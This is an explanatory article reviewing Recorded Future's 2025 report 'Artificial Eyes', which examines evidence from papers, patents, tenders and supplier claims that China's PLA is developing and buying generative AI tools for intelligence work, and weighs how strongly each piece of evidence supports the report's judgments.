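# "Artificial Eyes": Recorded Future's 2025 report on generative AI in Chinese military intelligence

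## What is the report, and how did its author reach her conclusions?

*Artificial Eyes: Generative AI in China's Military Intelligence* is a 28-page study of how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, approaches generative AI, meaning models trained on large datasets to produce text, images, video or other content. Insikt Group, the research division of the American company Recorded Future, published it on 17 June 2025, with Zoe Haver as lead author. Haver concluded that the PLA is interested in using generative AI for intelligence work, has designed tools for it and has likely bought some. She left open how far the PLA will adopt the technology for this work and how well it will perform.

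These conclusions concern ideas, designs, purchases and use. An officer who writes in a military newspaper that a chatbot could draft intelligence briefs is proposing an idea. An institute's patent application describes a design that may never be built. A purchase shows that some unit was ready to spend money. Most readers will want to know whether analysts use the tool in their daily work, which is the hardest of the four to observe from outside.

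### The publisher and the author

Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, which is information about hackers, hostile states and other dangers to an organisation. Mastercard agreed to buy the company from the investment firm Insight Partners for $2.65 billion, and said at the time that Recorded Future had more than 1,900 clients, including the governments of 45 countries and over half of the Fortune 100. Mastercard (2024) completed the purchase on 20 December 2024, six months before *Artificial Eyes* came out. According to Mastercard, Recorded Future continues to operate as a separate entity, and in November 2026 Mastercard (2026) still listed it as one of its companies.

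According to Recorded Future's page *Insikt Group® Research*, the group's analysts come from government, law enforcement, the military and intelligence agencies, and their work feeds the platform that customers pay for. The company's job notice *Threat Intelligence Analyst* lists both reports for clients and posts for its public blog among an analyst's duties. Haver is a senior analyst who reads Mandarin and specialises in the PLA. She previously worked on the subject for Radio Free Asia, the US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute and the research group C4ADS, among others.

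Recorded Future sells warnings about threats, so it has some interest in finding threats to report. Haver qualifies her claims more than marketing material would, but the publisher's business is still a good reason to check the evidence for each of her findings.

### The earlier report, *Private Eyes*

Haver (2023) had already described in *Private Eyes* how the PLA exploits open sources: foreign news sites, social media, journals, government documents and commercial databases. She compiled 50 projects from procurement records (notices inviting bids or announcing the winners) dated January 2019 to January 2023. One army unit wanted a report and a database on the American Abrams and German Leopard 2 tanks. Another wanted translated material on how the US and Taiwanese marine corps plan to fight. A navy unit ordered *Jane's Defence Weekly* and some two dozen other periodicals. The suppliers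 were state-owned companies, research institutes, universities and private firms, and Haver profiled five of the private firms. One of them, DataExa, appears in the 2025 report as a seller of generative AI.

Two of the tenders show that the PLA was trying to automate the reading of foreign text before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which helps to explain its later interest in generative AI. In September 2020 an entity linked to the Academy of Military Science (AMS), a PLA research body, complained that its staff still browsed foreign websites by hand, pasted what they found into files and translated it themselves. It wanted web crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically), machine translation and text-analysis software instead. In April 2022 an army unit asked for a system that would capture foreign websites, clean and translate the contents, and pass them to an internal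 network where staff could search them.

*Artificial Eyes* extends the earlier report's account of crawlers and translation software to models that can summarise the collected material, answer an analyst's questions about it and draft intelligence reports. Haver also asks what PLA researchers fear from the technology, which foreign and Chinese models the PLA and its suppliers have built on, and whether Chinese counterintelligence could use the same tools to feed convincing fakes to Western analysts. Her central claim is weaker than in 2023, when she stated as fact that the PLA was using new technologies to exploit open sources. In 2025 she judged only that parts of China's military were likely beginning to apply generative AI to intelligence tasks.

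### Intelligence work in outline

Intelligence staff usually describe their work as a cycle of planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The unit that was interested in the Abrams, for example, would plan by deciding what it needs to know, such as how the tank's defensive systems have changed. It would collect articles, manuals and pictures, process them by translating and sorting, and analyse what they show. Then it would disseminate a report to the commanders or engineers who need it, and evaluate afterwards whether the report was accurate and useful. Language software is most obviously useful in the middle of this cycle, where most of the reading and writing happens, although one of the patents Haver discusses covers all six steps.

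Specialists also sort intelligence by where it comes from. Five kinds matter for the report:

- Open-source intelligence (OSINT) draws on material that any member of the public can lawfully obtain.
- Human intelligence (HUMINT) comes from people, such as agents and their contacts.
- Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from communications and other electronic signals.
- Geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) comes from maps, satellite images and other data about places.
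- Technical intelligence (TECHINT) deals with the features and performance of foreign weapons and equipment.

Haver also often writes about science and technology (S&T) intelligence, which is intelligence about other countries' research, technology and weapons development. The term refers to the subject of the intelligence, so an S&T analyst may draw on any of the five types. Most of the tools described in *Artificial Eyes* handle open sources.

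### Language models and fine-tuning

Most of the generative AI models in the report are large language models (LLMs), the type behind ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on a very large amount of text, adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts well how a passage continues. A model that can do this can also translate, summarise, answer questions and write reports. It can also produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, and it has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. Both weaknesses are serious for an intelligence service, which needs accurate, recent information.

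Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on specialised data. To make a model better at writing military news briefs, engineers might show it thousands of articles paired with expert-written briefs and adjust its parameters until its own briefs are similar. This takes far less data and computing power than building a model from scratch. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a variant listed in Haver's glossary, needs even less computing power because it changes only a relatively small number of the parameters.

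How a developer releases a model determines who can fine-tune it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run and retrain it on their own machines without the developer's help or knowledge. (Haver uses the more common term "open-source".) The developer of a proprietary model keeps the parameters and lets customers use the model through an online service. Haver judged that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely used both types of model, foreign and Chinese, to build intelligence tools. She also thought it likely that they prioritise fine-tuned models, having probably seen that general-purpose ones fall short in intelligence work.

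### How Haver gathered and sorted the evidence

Haver worked from articles in PLA media, academic papers by PLA personnel, patent applications and procurement records from the PLA and the defence industry, and what Chinese defence contractors publish about themselves. She also used data from Recorded Future's platform. Most of the material dates from 2023 onward, when generative AI began to attract wide attention. One exception is a June 2020 article in a PLA newspaper on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio.

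Sorting the projects was harder because Chinese writers and officials often use the term "large model" (大模型), which covers LLMs but also big models that generate nothing. Haver therefore counted a "large model" as generative AI only when other information confirmed it. In one tender, for example, the buyer asked for a large model that would answer questions and write reports, as generative models do. She set aside fifteen other projects as plausible but unconfirmed because the documents contained too little information about the model, its data or its purpose.

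The rule guards against inflated numbers, but it probably leaves out some real cases. Haver was more inclusive when a source described an LLM doing a job that may not count as generative, such as picking events out of news text and filing them in a database. She still treated these uses as relevant, so the report covers a little more than its title suggests, including some uses of generative models for sorting and labelling.

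She does not list her search terms or say how many documents she examined in all, so readers cannot judge how common her findings are across the PLA.

### What "likely" means

Words such as "likely" have fixed meanings in the report. Recorded Future follows Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for written analysis in US intelligence agencies. The directive defines seven grades of probability, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). Haver uses three of them for most of her argument.

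| Term | Probability | A judgment of this grade in *Artificial Eyes* |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | The PLA has bought generative AI for intelligence purposes |
| Very likely | 80–95% | The PLA and the defence industry have adapted foreign and Chinese LLMs for intelligence tasks |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% | The belief that older methods are too slow and inaccurate has driven the PLA and the defence industry to adopt new intelligence technology |

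Haver states the PLA's interest and its design work as fact, without a probability term. On purchases she says "likely", which means a 20 to 45 per cent chance that she is wrong. These figures reflect an analyst's judgment rather than a calculation from data. When Haver writes "reportedly" or "purportedly", she is passing on someone else's claim without giving a probability.

Uncertainty also compounds when a conclusion depends on more than one hedged claim. Suppose a buyer is "likely" a PLA unit and the sale "likely" went through. If "likely" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance and the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is between 30 and 64 per cent, so the combined claim may well need a weaker word than "likely". Several separate cases make it more probable that the PLA bought something, because only one of them has to be sound.

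ODNI separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence, which depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and on the reasoning. Two forecasters, one with a single good source and the other with fifty, might both call an event "likely" but with very different confidence. Recorded Future says that it uses the American confidence levels too, but Haver attaches none to her findings in *Artificial Eyes*. Her readers have to examine the evidence to judge how well it supports each "likely".

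### Limits of the evidence

Haver's sources show what particular people and organisations in the PLA and the defence industry are likely exploring, but she cautions that they do not necessarily represent official PLA policy. She had explained in *Private Eyes* that she uses such sources because the Chinese party-state rarely releases information about its internal decisions, especially on intelligence, so outsiders have to piece together a picture from what people inside the system publish. That picture will leave out whatever the PLA keeps secret, which is most likely to include its most sensitive projects.

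Haver also did not test whether any of the tools work. When a company announces that its model can check one piece of intelligence against another, or spot a threat early, she reports the claim without judging whether it is true. She advises scepticism because those who develop or sell such tools likely have an incentive to exaggerate what they can do and play down their faults. This warning applies to much of her material, since patent applicants and contractors are describing their own inventions and products. Tenders come from the buyer, but they describe what the buyer hoped to get, not what it received.

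Readers can check Haver's descriptions of the patents against the originals, but for the purchases they have to rely on her summaries of documents in her employer's files. She links each patent to its entry on Google Patents, where anyone can read the full application. She also gives archived links for most of the newspaper articles and company pages, and cites the academic papers by author, title and journal. For the procurement records, she says only in her footnotes that Insikt Group holds the source documents. She gives the Chinese titles and months of the three most important tenders, so readers could search for the original notices, but she doesn't provide copies or links. *Private Eyes* had the same gap, although its appendix listed all 50 projects. *Artificial Eyes* describes the fifteen unconfirmed projects of 2025 only in general terms.

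## What do PLA writers and patents propose to do with generative AI?

In the earliest article on the subject that Haver found in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, Yang Baosheng warned in June 2020 that rival intelligence agencies could use deepfakes to interfere with one another's work. The newspaper's articles on generative AI in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, were more hopeful. Hu Xiaofeng predicted in March that ChatGPT could help commanders make better decisions by processing large amounts of battlefield information. In April Mao Weihao wrote that it could assist peacetime analysts who face more online material than they can read, and that in wartime it could save intelligence staff some work by merging battlefield reports into a single account of the situation.

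By August 2024 the claims had become more specific. Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing wrote that large models can draft intelligence briefs, pick out the main points and predict how a battle will change. They also compared such models to encyclopedias, which are limited to what they already contain, and concluded that a model cannot replace fresh intelligence. That is true of a model on its own, but developers were already using software to fetch current documents and give them to the model along with the question. The most ambitious of the patents below relies on something similar.

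### What the researchers hoped and feared

In November 2023 Tang Shanhong and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science (AMS) Military Science Information Research Center (MSIRC) published an article on S&T intelligence that went into more detail than the newspaper. Haver summarises it at length. They presented generative AI as an assistant to analysts and did not argue that it could replace them. They wrote that an analyst with a new assignment could ask a model to explain the basics of an unfamiliar technical field. The model could also compare documents, look for connections in large datasets, suggest scenarios the analyst had not considered, check the analyst's conclusions for bias, and find pictures and statistics for the finished product.

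Tang and colleagues list about as many risks. A technological competitor could use the same tools to forge technical documents and mislead China's analysts. Models deal poorly with uncertain or biased information, may leak data, and cannot reliably explain their answers. No developer had built an LLM specifically for defence S&T intelligence, and there was too little suitable text to train one, partly because state secrets and sensitive intelligence are hard to use as training data. They therefore advised the field to introduce generative AI gradually and evaluate the results. Meanwhile, it should build better text collections and models, have people and machines work on a problem in alternating rounds, and develop ways to trace and verify what a model writes.

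Sun Yazhou and colleagues, also at the MSIRC, were more enthusiastic and more alarmed. In *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control* (2024), they argued that tools like ChatGPT could greatly strengthen intelligence in command systems by improving situational awareness and decision support. They also warned that the tools' limits could lead to catastrophe. A false statement that an analyst might have time to catch in a draft report could, in a command system, reach a commander who is about to act on it.

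Other researchers worried about how generative AI would affect their sources. In September 2024 a team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) argued that deepfakes make it much harder to exploit the internet for intelligence. Two months later researchers at the People's Public Security University of China, which is outside the PLA, made a similar point about AI-written disinformation. Others at that university had raised a political objection in June. They noted that an American company had developed ChatGPT and trained it largely on English text. They feared that careless use would bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work and weaken the Communist Party's control over it, though an AMS institute applied that same month for a patent on a method that uses an OpenAI model.

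PLA researchers also study how the US military uses the technology, probably to copy what works. In May 2024 Chen Ting of the AMS War Research Institute said that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had begun a programme a year earlier to test generative AI on open sources. Chen stressed that the unit required the tool to help analysts edit and distribute their work, meet the unit's AI standards and run inside the Pentagon's own information systems.

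The phrase "military intelligence" may mislead readers who search for more of this literature in English. In *Research and insights on multimodal large models in military intelligence*, Lei, Wu and Wang (2026) are optimistic about models that handle images and other data as well as text, but they use the phrase to translate 军事智能, which means military AI. The Chinese word for the work of intelligence services is 情报.

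The doubts about accuracy concern models from 2023 and 2024, and may not apply to newer ones. Better models help less with the other problems, because secret documents remain hard to use for training and a convincing forgery can still fool an analyst who has an excellent model.

### ChatBIT, a model that researchers built and tested

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* that the LLMs then in use hallucinated too badly for their output to be used directly in military OSINT. To reduce these errors, they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters that Meta had introduced in early 2023. The resulting model, ChatBIT, answers questions on military subjects. Three of the six authors, including the first, worked at the Beijing Institute of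 Technology, one at another civilian university and two at AMS institutes.

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT only with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same Meta model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Researchers usually report these scores on a scale of 0 to 100, so the lead is modest. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer that repeated the reference almost word for word but got a missile's range wrong by a factor of ten would still score well. The scores are therefore a poor measure of hallucination, the problem the team had set out to solve.

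Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, describes two of the test questions. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a full and correct answer, while Vicuna-13B got it wrong. Vicuna-13B gave only a superficial answer to a question about how to measure a weapon's contribution to combat power. Cheung takes such results as signs of a powerful model and writes that AMS experts consider it ready for deployment. The developers chose both examples and compared ChatBIT with one weak competitor, so the results are weak evidence for that. ChatBIT does show that AMS researchers had worked with a foreign model, although Llama's licence forbids military use. Meta can do little to enforce that ban on an open-weight model.

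### OSRAC's patent, step by step

The most ambitious design in *Artificial Eyes* comes from the arms industry. The Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China (OSRAC), part of the state-owned arms maker NORINCO, applied for a patent (CN119475217A) on a model that would draw on all five kinds of intelligence and support the whole intelligence cycle. Haver dates the application to December 2024 in her key findings and to October 2024 in the body of the report. October is more likely to be right, because her footnote gives the exact day, 24 October. The patent office granted the application in May 2025.

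The process begins with collecting and cleaning data from the five kinds of sources. OSRAC then sorts the data with what it calls "data models", two for each kind of intelligence. Most of these are ways of organising or analysing information and are unrelated to language models.

| Intelligence | Data models | What they would handle |
|---|---|---|
| OSINT | Entity-relationship; text analysis | Links among people, organisations, events and places; keywords, themes and emotions in text |
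| HUMINT | Graph database; event-driven | Networks of agents and contacts; meetings and messages |
| SIGINT | Time series; network traffic | Changes in signals over time; sources and destinations of internet traffic |
| GEOINT | Geographic information system; multidimensional | Maps and satellite images; how places relate to times and events |
| TECHINT | Characteristics library; association rules | Performance of weapons; common technical origins and patterns of use |

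OSRAC would build nine datasets from the organised data, including one of intelligence reports, one on the intelligence that combat units require, and one of guidelines on tactics and strategy. These nine would feed two further datasets with quite different purposes.

The first is an "intelligence vector dataset", which the system updates in real time. A vector is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so software can find passages similar to a question even when they use different words. The system uses this dataset to help write the model's inputs, so the model can work with reports that arrived after its training. This addresses Liu and Wang's objection about encyclopedias.

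The second is an instruction-tuning dataset, which pairs instructions with the responses the model should learn to give. Military specialists filter, correct and add to these examples, and OSRAC would update the set periodically. It would use the examples to fine-tune a military LLM based on ChatGLM, a family of open-weight models from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Parameter-efficient methods would keep the cost down. The model can thus get new facts immediately from the vector dataset, while it gradually learns how to do intelligence work from the experts' examples.

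The last component is a set of prompt templates, which are standard forms for giving the model a task. Each specifies a role, an instruction, the context, the input data and the desired output. In the template for retrieving information, the role might be an OSINT analyst and the instruction might be to find material about a certain region. The context could be a current crisis, and the input data could be news reports from a given period. The output could be a report with sources, times and locations. Other templates go beyond intelligence work and instruct the model to draw up plans for a commander.

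In a hypothetical example of how the parts would fit together, a local newspaper reports the arrival of four missile launchers at the fictional port of Karsa and prints a photograph.

1. Software collects the article. The OSINT data models link the launchers to Karsa and to the brigade that owns them, the geographic system puts the port on a map, and the characteristics library helps to identify the type of launcher.
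2. The system stores the article in the vector dataset.
3. An officer asks what has changed on that coast during the past week. The software searches the vector dataset, finds the article and puts it into the retrieval template.
4. The model drafts a report that gives the newspaper as its source, with the date and place.
5. A specialist corrects the draft. The correction may later enter the tuning dataset and improve the model's next reports.

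If the newspaper had printed a planted story, the draft would probably repeat it unless another source contradicted it. OSRAC claims that the model can evaluate whether intelligence is valid and accurate, which is the last step of the cycle. This claim is ambitious, given that the AMS researchers worried about the accuracy of the technology itself.

The design also depends on data that OSRAC may not have. Newspaper articles are public, but agents' reports and intercepted signals belong to intelligence services, and NORINCO is a weapons manufacturer. The PLA would have to supply the reports and intercepts or train the model itself, and would run into the secrecy problem that Tang and colleagues had described a year earlier. Haver cites no test of a finished model.

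### Five applications from PLA institutes

The PLA's own patent applications are narrower, which makes them more believable. Three AMS institutes and NUDT filed five of them between June and December 2024.

| Filer, month in 2024 | Task | Models named in Haver's summary |
|---|---|---|
| AMS War Research Institute, June | Turn online reports of events into datasets | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| NUDT, September | Event extraction | None |
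| AMS Systems Engineering Institute, September | Summarise open-source material | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, three versions of Llama, Gopher, Chinchilla, Sparrow; ChatGLM-6B, ERNIE Bot, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Qwen-VL |
| NUDT, October | Process satellite imagery | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B |
| AMS MSIRC, December | Write Chinese briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM; ChatGLM, Qwen, a Baichuan model |

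The MSIRC's application continues the work on ChatBIT. Its first-named inventor, Geng Guotong, has the same name and employer as one of ChatBIT's authors. The applicants make the familiar argument that general models lack the depth of understanding and judgment that military OSINT requires, and they propose to fine-tune one. The task is similar to what an AMS-linked entity requested in its 2020 tender.

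The Systems Engineering Institute wants to produce summaries cheaply. According to its title, its patent application describes a system that combines LLMs with lightweight language models and is based on distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A small model that has learned to summarise from a large one costs much less to run, which matters to an organisation that wants to process foreign news in bulk.

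In NUDT's satellite application, a user asks in ordinary language for information about a target. An agent, meaning software that plans and carries out steps on its own, determines that the task requires satellite survey data and images, prepares the data and analyses the target area. The application's language models, Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B, process text and code but not images, so they presumably choose and arrange the steps while other software examines the images.

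The remaining two applications deal with events. Event extraction means finding in a text what happened, who took part, when and where, and entering the answers in fixed fields. Given a sentence about a frigate joining a fleet on Tuesday, a program would record the type of event, the ship, the fleet and the date. With thousands of such records, an analyst can count events, map them and notice when the pattern changes. *CMNEE* (2024) is a dataset of events from Chinese military news, created because most research on the task had dealt with general news or finance. NUDT proposes using an LLM to support the extraction. The War Research Institute would use one to label political, economic and other events from the internet accurately and with little human labour. It regards the resulting data as a supplement to traditional intelligence.

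Interest in this kind of sorting continued after *Artificial Eyes* came out. In *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, Li, Liu and Zheng (2025) used an LLM for a simpler task, picking out times and the names of people, organisations and places. Two of the three work for a body under the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Li and colleagues combined fine-tuning with retrieval of expert knowledge, much as OSRAC had proposed, and reported that a small general-purpose model could be turned into an efficient specialised one at little cost.

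### Naming a model and using it

A patent application shows that its inventors worked out a method in enough detail to describe it and that their employer thought it worth protecting, but not that anyone built the system. Examiners judge from the documents whether an invention is new, inventive and of practical use, and do not run the software. The two patents granted, one to OSRAC and one to NUDT for event extraction, are therefore not evidence of how well the systems perform. Haver reads the filings as a sign that the PLA is likely serious about testing and using generative AI for intelligence. That reading is reasonable given five applications in about six months, though researchers also file patents to advance their careers.

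There is evidence that one of the five, the War Research Institute's application, led to a result. *An Event Ontology and Dataset Construction Method for Strategic Operations Analysis* (Chen and Jia, 2025) describes an event dataset called EfSOA. Chen and Jia, who share their names with two of the application's three inventors, labelled a small number of texts by hand and had a fine-tuned LLM label the rest. The method in the application had very probably become a working research tool by then, although a research dataset is still some way from being something analysts can use in their work.

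These differences matter for Haver's finding that the PLA and the defence industry have "very likely" used foreign models to build intelligence tools. "Very likely" is almost too cautious for the claim that they have used at least one foreign model, because ChatBIT's developers say they retrained one of Meta's and publish the scores. NUDT's repeated references to two particular versions of Llama also suggest that its engineers had worked with them.

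The patents are weaker evidence for the use of OpenAI's models. The War Research Institute discusses fine-tuning through GPT-3.5 Turbo's interface, a specific technical step that is hard to explain as a passing mention. OpenAI does not release that model's parameters, so the institute would have had to send its training text to an American company. It could conceivably have done so with public news reports. But Chen and Jia do not name the LLM they fine-tuned, so we cannot confirm from their dataset that it was OpenAI's. NUDT put OpenAI's logo in the diagrams of its satellite application, but Haver rightly says it is unclear whether the university used any of the company's tools.

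The MSIRC's patent application lists BLOOM, an open-weight model from the international research project BigScience, as one of several possible models. Applicants often list alternatives, partly so that a competitor cannot avoid the patent by swapping one component for another. The best evidence that anyone in the defence industry worked with BLOOM comes from the supplier DataExa, which says it included the model in its development platform.

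A model's appearance on the Systems Engineering Institute's long list is weak evidence that the institute used it. The list includes Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, research models that Google DeepMind described in papers in 2021 and 2022. The company is not known to have released the parameters of any of them or offered them to the public as a service. Unless the institute had unreported access, it must have taken the three names from the research literature, and its mentions of GPT-4 and Claude may also come only from reading about them.

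## What shows that the PLA has bought or used such tools?

Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, most of them from late 2023 onward. She judged in only three cases that a buyer had likely acquired such technology for intelligence work, or had tried to. She could not confirm another fifteen projects, which involve large models that would collect, process or analyse data for purposes such as situational awareness, battlefield analysis, simulation and early warning. Some of these are probably also attempts to acquire generative AI for intelligence work, while others may involve large models that are not generative.

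| Date | Buyer | What the buyer wanted | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 714th Research Institute, China State Shipbuilding Corporation | Tools to prepare documents for a model used in S&T intelligence | None |
| November 2024 | Likely a PLA body | A system to detect signs of infectious disease online | Zhongke Wenge placed first |
| April 2025 | Unspecified PLA or defence-industry body | Web collection and translation, with a model to answer questions and write reports | None |

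Of the three cases, Haver reports a winning bidder only for the disease system. The evidence for the other two is a request, which fits her description of them as cases of "acquiring or seeking to acquire" but is weaker support for her main finding that the PLA has likely bought generative AI for intelligence.

### The three tenders

The April 2025 buyer wanted a contractor to gather, clean and translate material from news sites, social media and other sources. A large model would then analyse the material, answer questions about it and write reports. Army and AMS-linked buyers had requested similar work in 2020 and 2022, but without a language model. The 2025 buyer also requested precise human translation, alongside machine translation and software that reads text in images, so it apparently did not fully trust machines to do the work. Of the three projects, this one looks most like ordinary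 intelligence work. However, Haver does not say whether the buyer belonged to the PLA or to the arms industry, and she does not name a winner.

The disease system is the best documented case. The buyer wanted a generative model, with several modules built around it, to detect early signs of outbreaks in online data and supplement traditional disease monitoring. Haver judges that the PLA Center for Disease Prevention and Control very likely supervised the project, though she could not tell who issued the tender. The Beijing company Zhongke Wenge placed first in the bidding in December 2024. First place normally leads to a contract, but it doesn't show whether the company delivered a working system.

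The purchase with the strongest evidence, the disease-control centre's system, is also the one that fits "military intelligence" least well. Armed forces do treat disease as an intelligence subject. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has a National Center for Medical Intelligence, which studies outbreaks and other health risks abroad, and a commander who learns of an epidemic early can vaccinate troops or keep them away. The software would also use an OSINT method, reading online material to warn of a danger. But most people understand military intelligence as information about other countries' forces and intentions, while a disease-control centre mainly protects the health of its own side. Much depends on whether the system watches foreign websites, which is unclear from Haver's summary of the tender. If it scans only Chinese social media for outbreaks near barracks, it is public health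 work by an army.

The 714th Research Institute belongs to a state-owned shipbuilding company, not the PLA, though it has very likely done OSINT work before. In December 2020 the US government restricted exports to it for acquiring or trying to acquire American technology in support of the PLA. In August 2024 the institute issued a tender for software that would convert PDFs, Office files and web pages into text at 1,000 characters per second or more, extract pictures and tables, and filter out sensitive content. Engineers need such tools to prepare text for training or testing a model. The tools do not analyse the text, but they would help with the shortage of suitable training text that Tang and colleagues described in 2023. The project's title also includes tracing sources, which they had recommended too. The tender probably covers an early stage of work towards a model for S&T intelligence.

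### What is an "OpenAI interface"?

The institute also required one tool to support scoring, evaluation and feedback on a model's answers "based on an OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute was likely seeking to use OpenAI's technology, but the phrase may only mean that the tool had to work with OpenAI's API format, which many other developers' models also support.

A program that uses a language model over a network has to send requests in a format that the model's server accepts. OpenAI's format became a common standard because so many programmers had already written software for it. By August 2024 DeepSeek accepted requests in this format. So did vLLM, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machines, and the developers of ChatGLM2 had published a script that let their model do the same. An engineer could switch from GPT-4 to a locally run ChatGLM model by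 changing a web address, a password and the name of the model. The institute may simply have wanted a tool that works with any model that uses the standard format.

The circumstances also count against Haver's reading, because it would have been an odd time for the institute to make an important tool depend on an American company's servers. OpenAI had announced that it would block access to its interface from China and other unsupported countries from 9 July 2024, a month before the tender. The institute was already under American export restrictions, and it was worried enough about sensitive content to ask for a filter.

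Haver could still be right. In 2024 developers often used GPT-4 to score weaker models' answers, which is close to what the institute describes, and Chinese users could reach OpenAI's models through intermediaries. But the phrase alone does not show that Haver is probably right. The War Research Institute's patent application is better evidence of an interest in OpenAI's technology, because it names the interface of a particular OpenAI model.

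### What the DeepSeek count measures

By late May 2025 Haver had counted over 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement documents from the PLA and the defence industry. The Chinese company had released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. The earliest document dates from February, and most are from March, April and May. ChatGLM and Qwen appeared much less often. Haver concludes that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly.

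The figure counts references, and several can concern the same document, so the number of documents is lower. If each document accounted for three references, there would be about fifty documents. The number of projects could be smaller still, because one project can produce a tender, a correction and an award notice. The count also combines the PLA with its suppliers. It is still good evidence of a sudden, wide interest in DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* later examined the subject using records from a PLA procurement platform.

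The count is not evidence that the PLA uses these tools for intelligence, and Haver says plainly that the documents do not reveal any such use. The PLA runs hospitals, universities and supply depots, any of which might want a chatbot for paperwork. She relies on two suppliers' statements about themselves to connect generative AI with the PLA's intelligence staff.

### DataExa and the Tianji model

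Hong Wanfu founded DataExa, which has its offices in the south-eastern city of Xiamen, in 2014. The company says its clients include the PLA's army and navy, its regional theatre commands and two departments of the Central Military Commission. In 2023 it launched Tianji, which it calls China's first military large model. DataExa claims that Tianji serves more than 70 scenarios, including combat command, the coordination of swarms of unmanned vehicles and the simulation of strategy. It says the model helps intelligence analysts by cleaning and organising data, writing reports, answering questions in real time and warning of threats.

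Haver judges that DataExa likely used several foreign and Chinese models to develop Tianji. In October 2023 the company said it had built Tianji with a development platform that includes ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM. A platform can include models that no finished product uses, so this is weak evidence that Tianji itself uses Llama or BLOOM. The evidence for ChatGLM is stronger, because video of Tianji's user interface from November 2023 indicates that the intelligence chatbot runs on it. In September 2024 DataExa applied for a patent on a method of fine-tuning Alibaba Cloud's Qwen, intended to make a military model more accurate and less prone to hallucination.

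China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a 2026 newsletter article, lists versions of Tianji with 7, 14, 72 and more than 130 billion parameters. Alibaba has released Qwen models in the first three sizes, and the ChatGLM family began with a 130-billion-parameter model. These matches also suggest, but do not prove, that DataExa adapts Chinese open-weight models and sells them under its own name. The largest version of Tianji apparently needs six of Huawei's Ascend chips, so a customer could run it without American hardware or an outside connection.

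Haver cites no contract for Tianji. She had already established in *Private Eyes* that DataExa supplies the PLA with an OSINT platform, and it is reasonable to expect such a supplier to offer its old customers the new product. Whether they took it is harder to say. The uses that China: Technosphere describes seem to come mostly from the company's own material:

- A theatre command plans the transport of ammunition with Tianji.
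- A defence academy plans strikes on targets that may soon move or disappear.
- A command academy asks how a certain tank performs at high altitude.
- A joint operations centre cut the sequence from threat assessment to damage assessment to eight seconds.

Only the academy's questions about the tank resemble intelligence work. Other sample questions concern the radars on the aircraft carrier *USS George Washington* and the aircraft on *Nimitz*-class carriers, details that a good reference book could provide. The newsletter gives one procurement record, in which DataExa supplies a "training platform" based on a large model to a customer in Changsha. The buyer may be NUDT, which has its main campus there, but the city is the only clue. Even if NUDT is the buyer, the platform may be for students or engineers rather than intelligence analysts. In March 2026, DataExa launched MilClaw, a military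 version of the AI agent OpenClaw.

### TRS and the Tuotian model

TRS Information Technology (拓尔思) has worked on Chinese text search since 1993 and is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Its full 2024 annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), is a better source than a promotional video because the company's directors are legally liable for false statements in it. Haver used the much shorter summary, *2024 年年度报告摘要* (2025), which omits several relevant details.

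TRS launched its Tuotian large model in June 2023 and has since built nine specialised models from it, for banks, police forces, newspapers and others. One is for open-source intelligence. In one example TRS gives, a user asks for the last six months of material on quantum computing, and the model reports how much there is and how the volume is changing. In another, a user wants to follow research on new aerospace materials, and the model suggests keywords to monitor. The model can also translate, extract events and compile reports, and TRS lists "personality identification" among its functions. The company says analysts use their own expertise to check the model's output.

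TRS's OSINT business earned 24.89 million RMB in 2024 (about $3.4 million), more than twice as much as the year before but only about 3 per cent of the company's revenue of 777 million. Over 13 million came from data services connected with protecting China's interests overseas. TRS as a whole lost 94 million RMB that year, so its managers had a strong incentive to present its growing lines of business favourably.

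Haver also reports that TRS gained 90 new defence customers, but 93 per cent of them bought OSINT data and knowledge services rather than an AI model. The other six or so bought something else, such as an analysis platform to run on their own computers. TRS may well use Tuotian to prepare the data and reports it sells. If so, TRS's own staff operate the model and the defence customers receive its output.

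### Does the PLA use DeepSeek for intelligence?

Haver judges that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek's LLMs for intelligence, because TRS claims to have provided a DeepSeek-based OSINT model to the PLA. TRS says separately that DeepSeek became the base of its Tuotian model in April 2024, and that Tuotian's OSINT version is in place at "multiple defence departments", the PLA's National Defense University and NUDT. Haver's conclusion is sound only if the version these customers received runs on DeepSeek and they use it for intelligence work.

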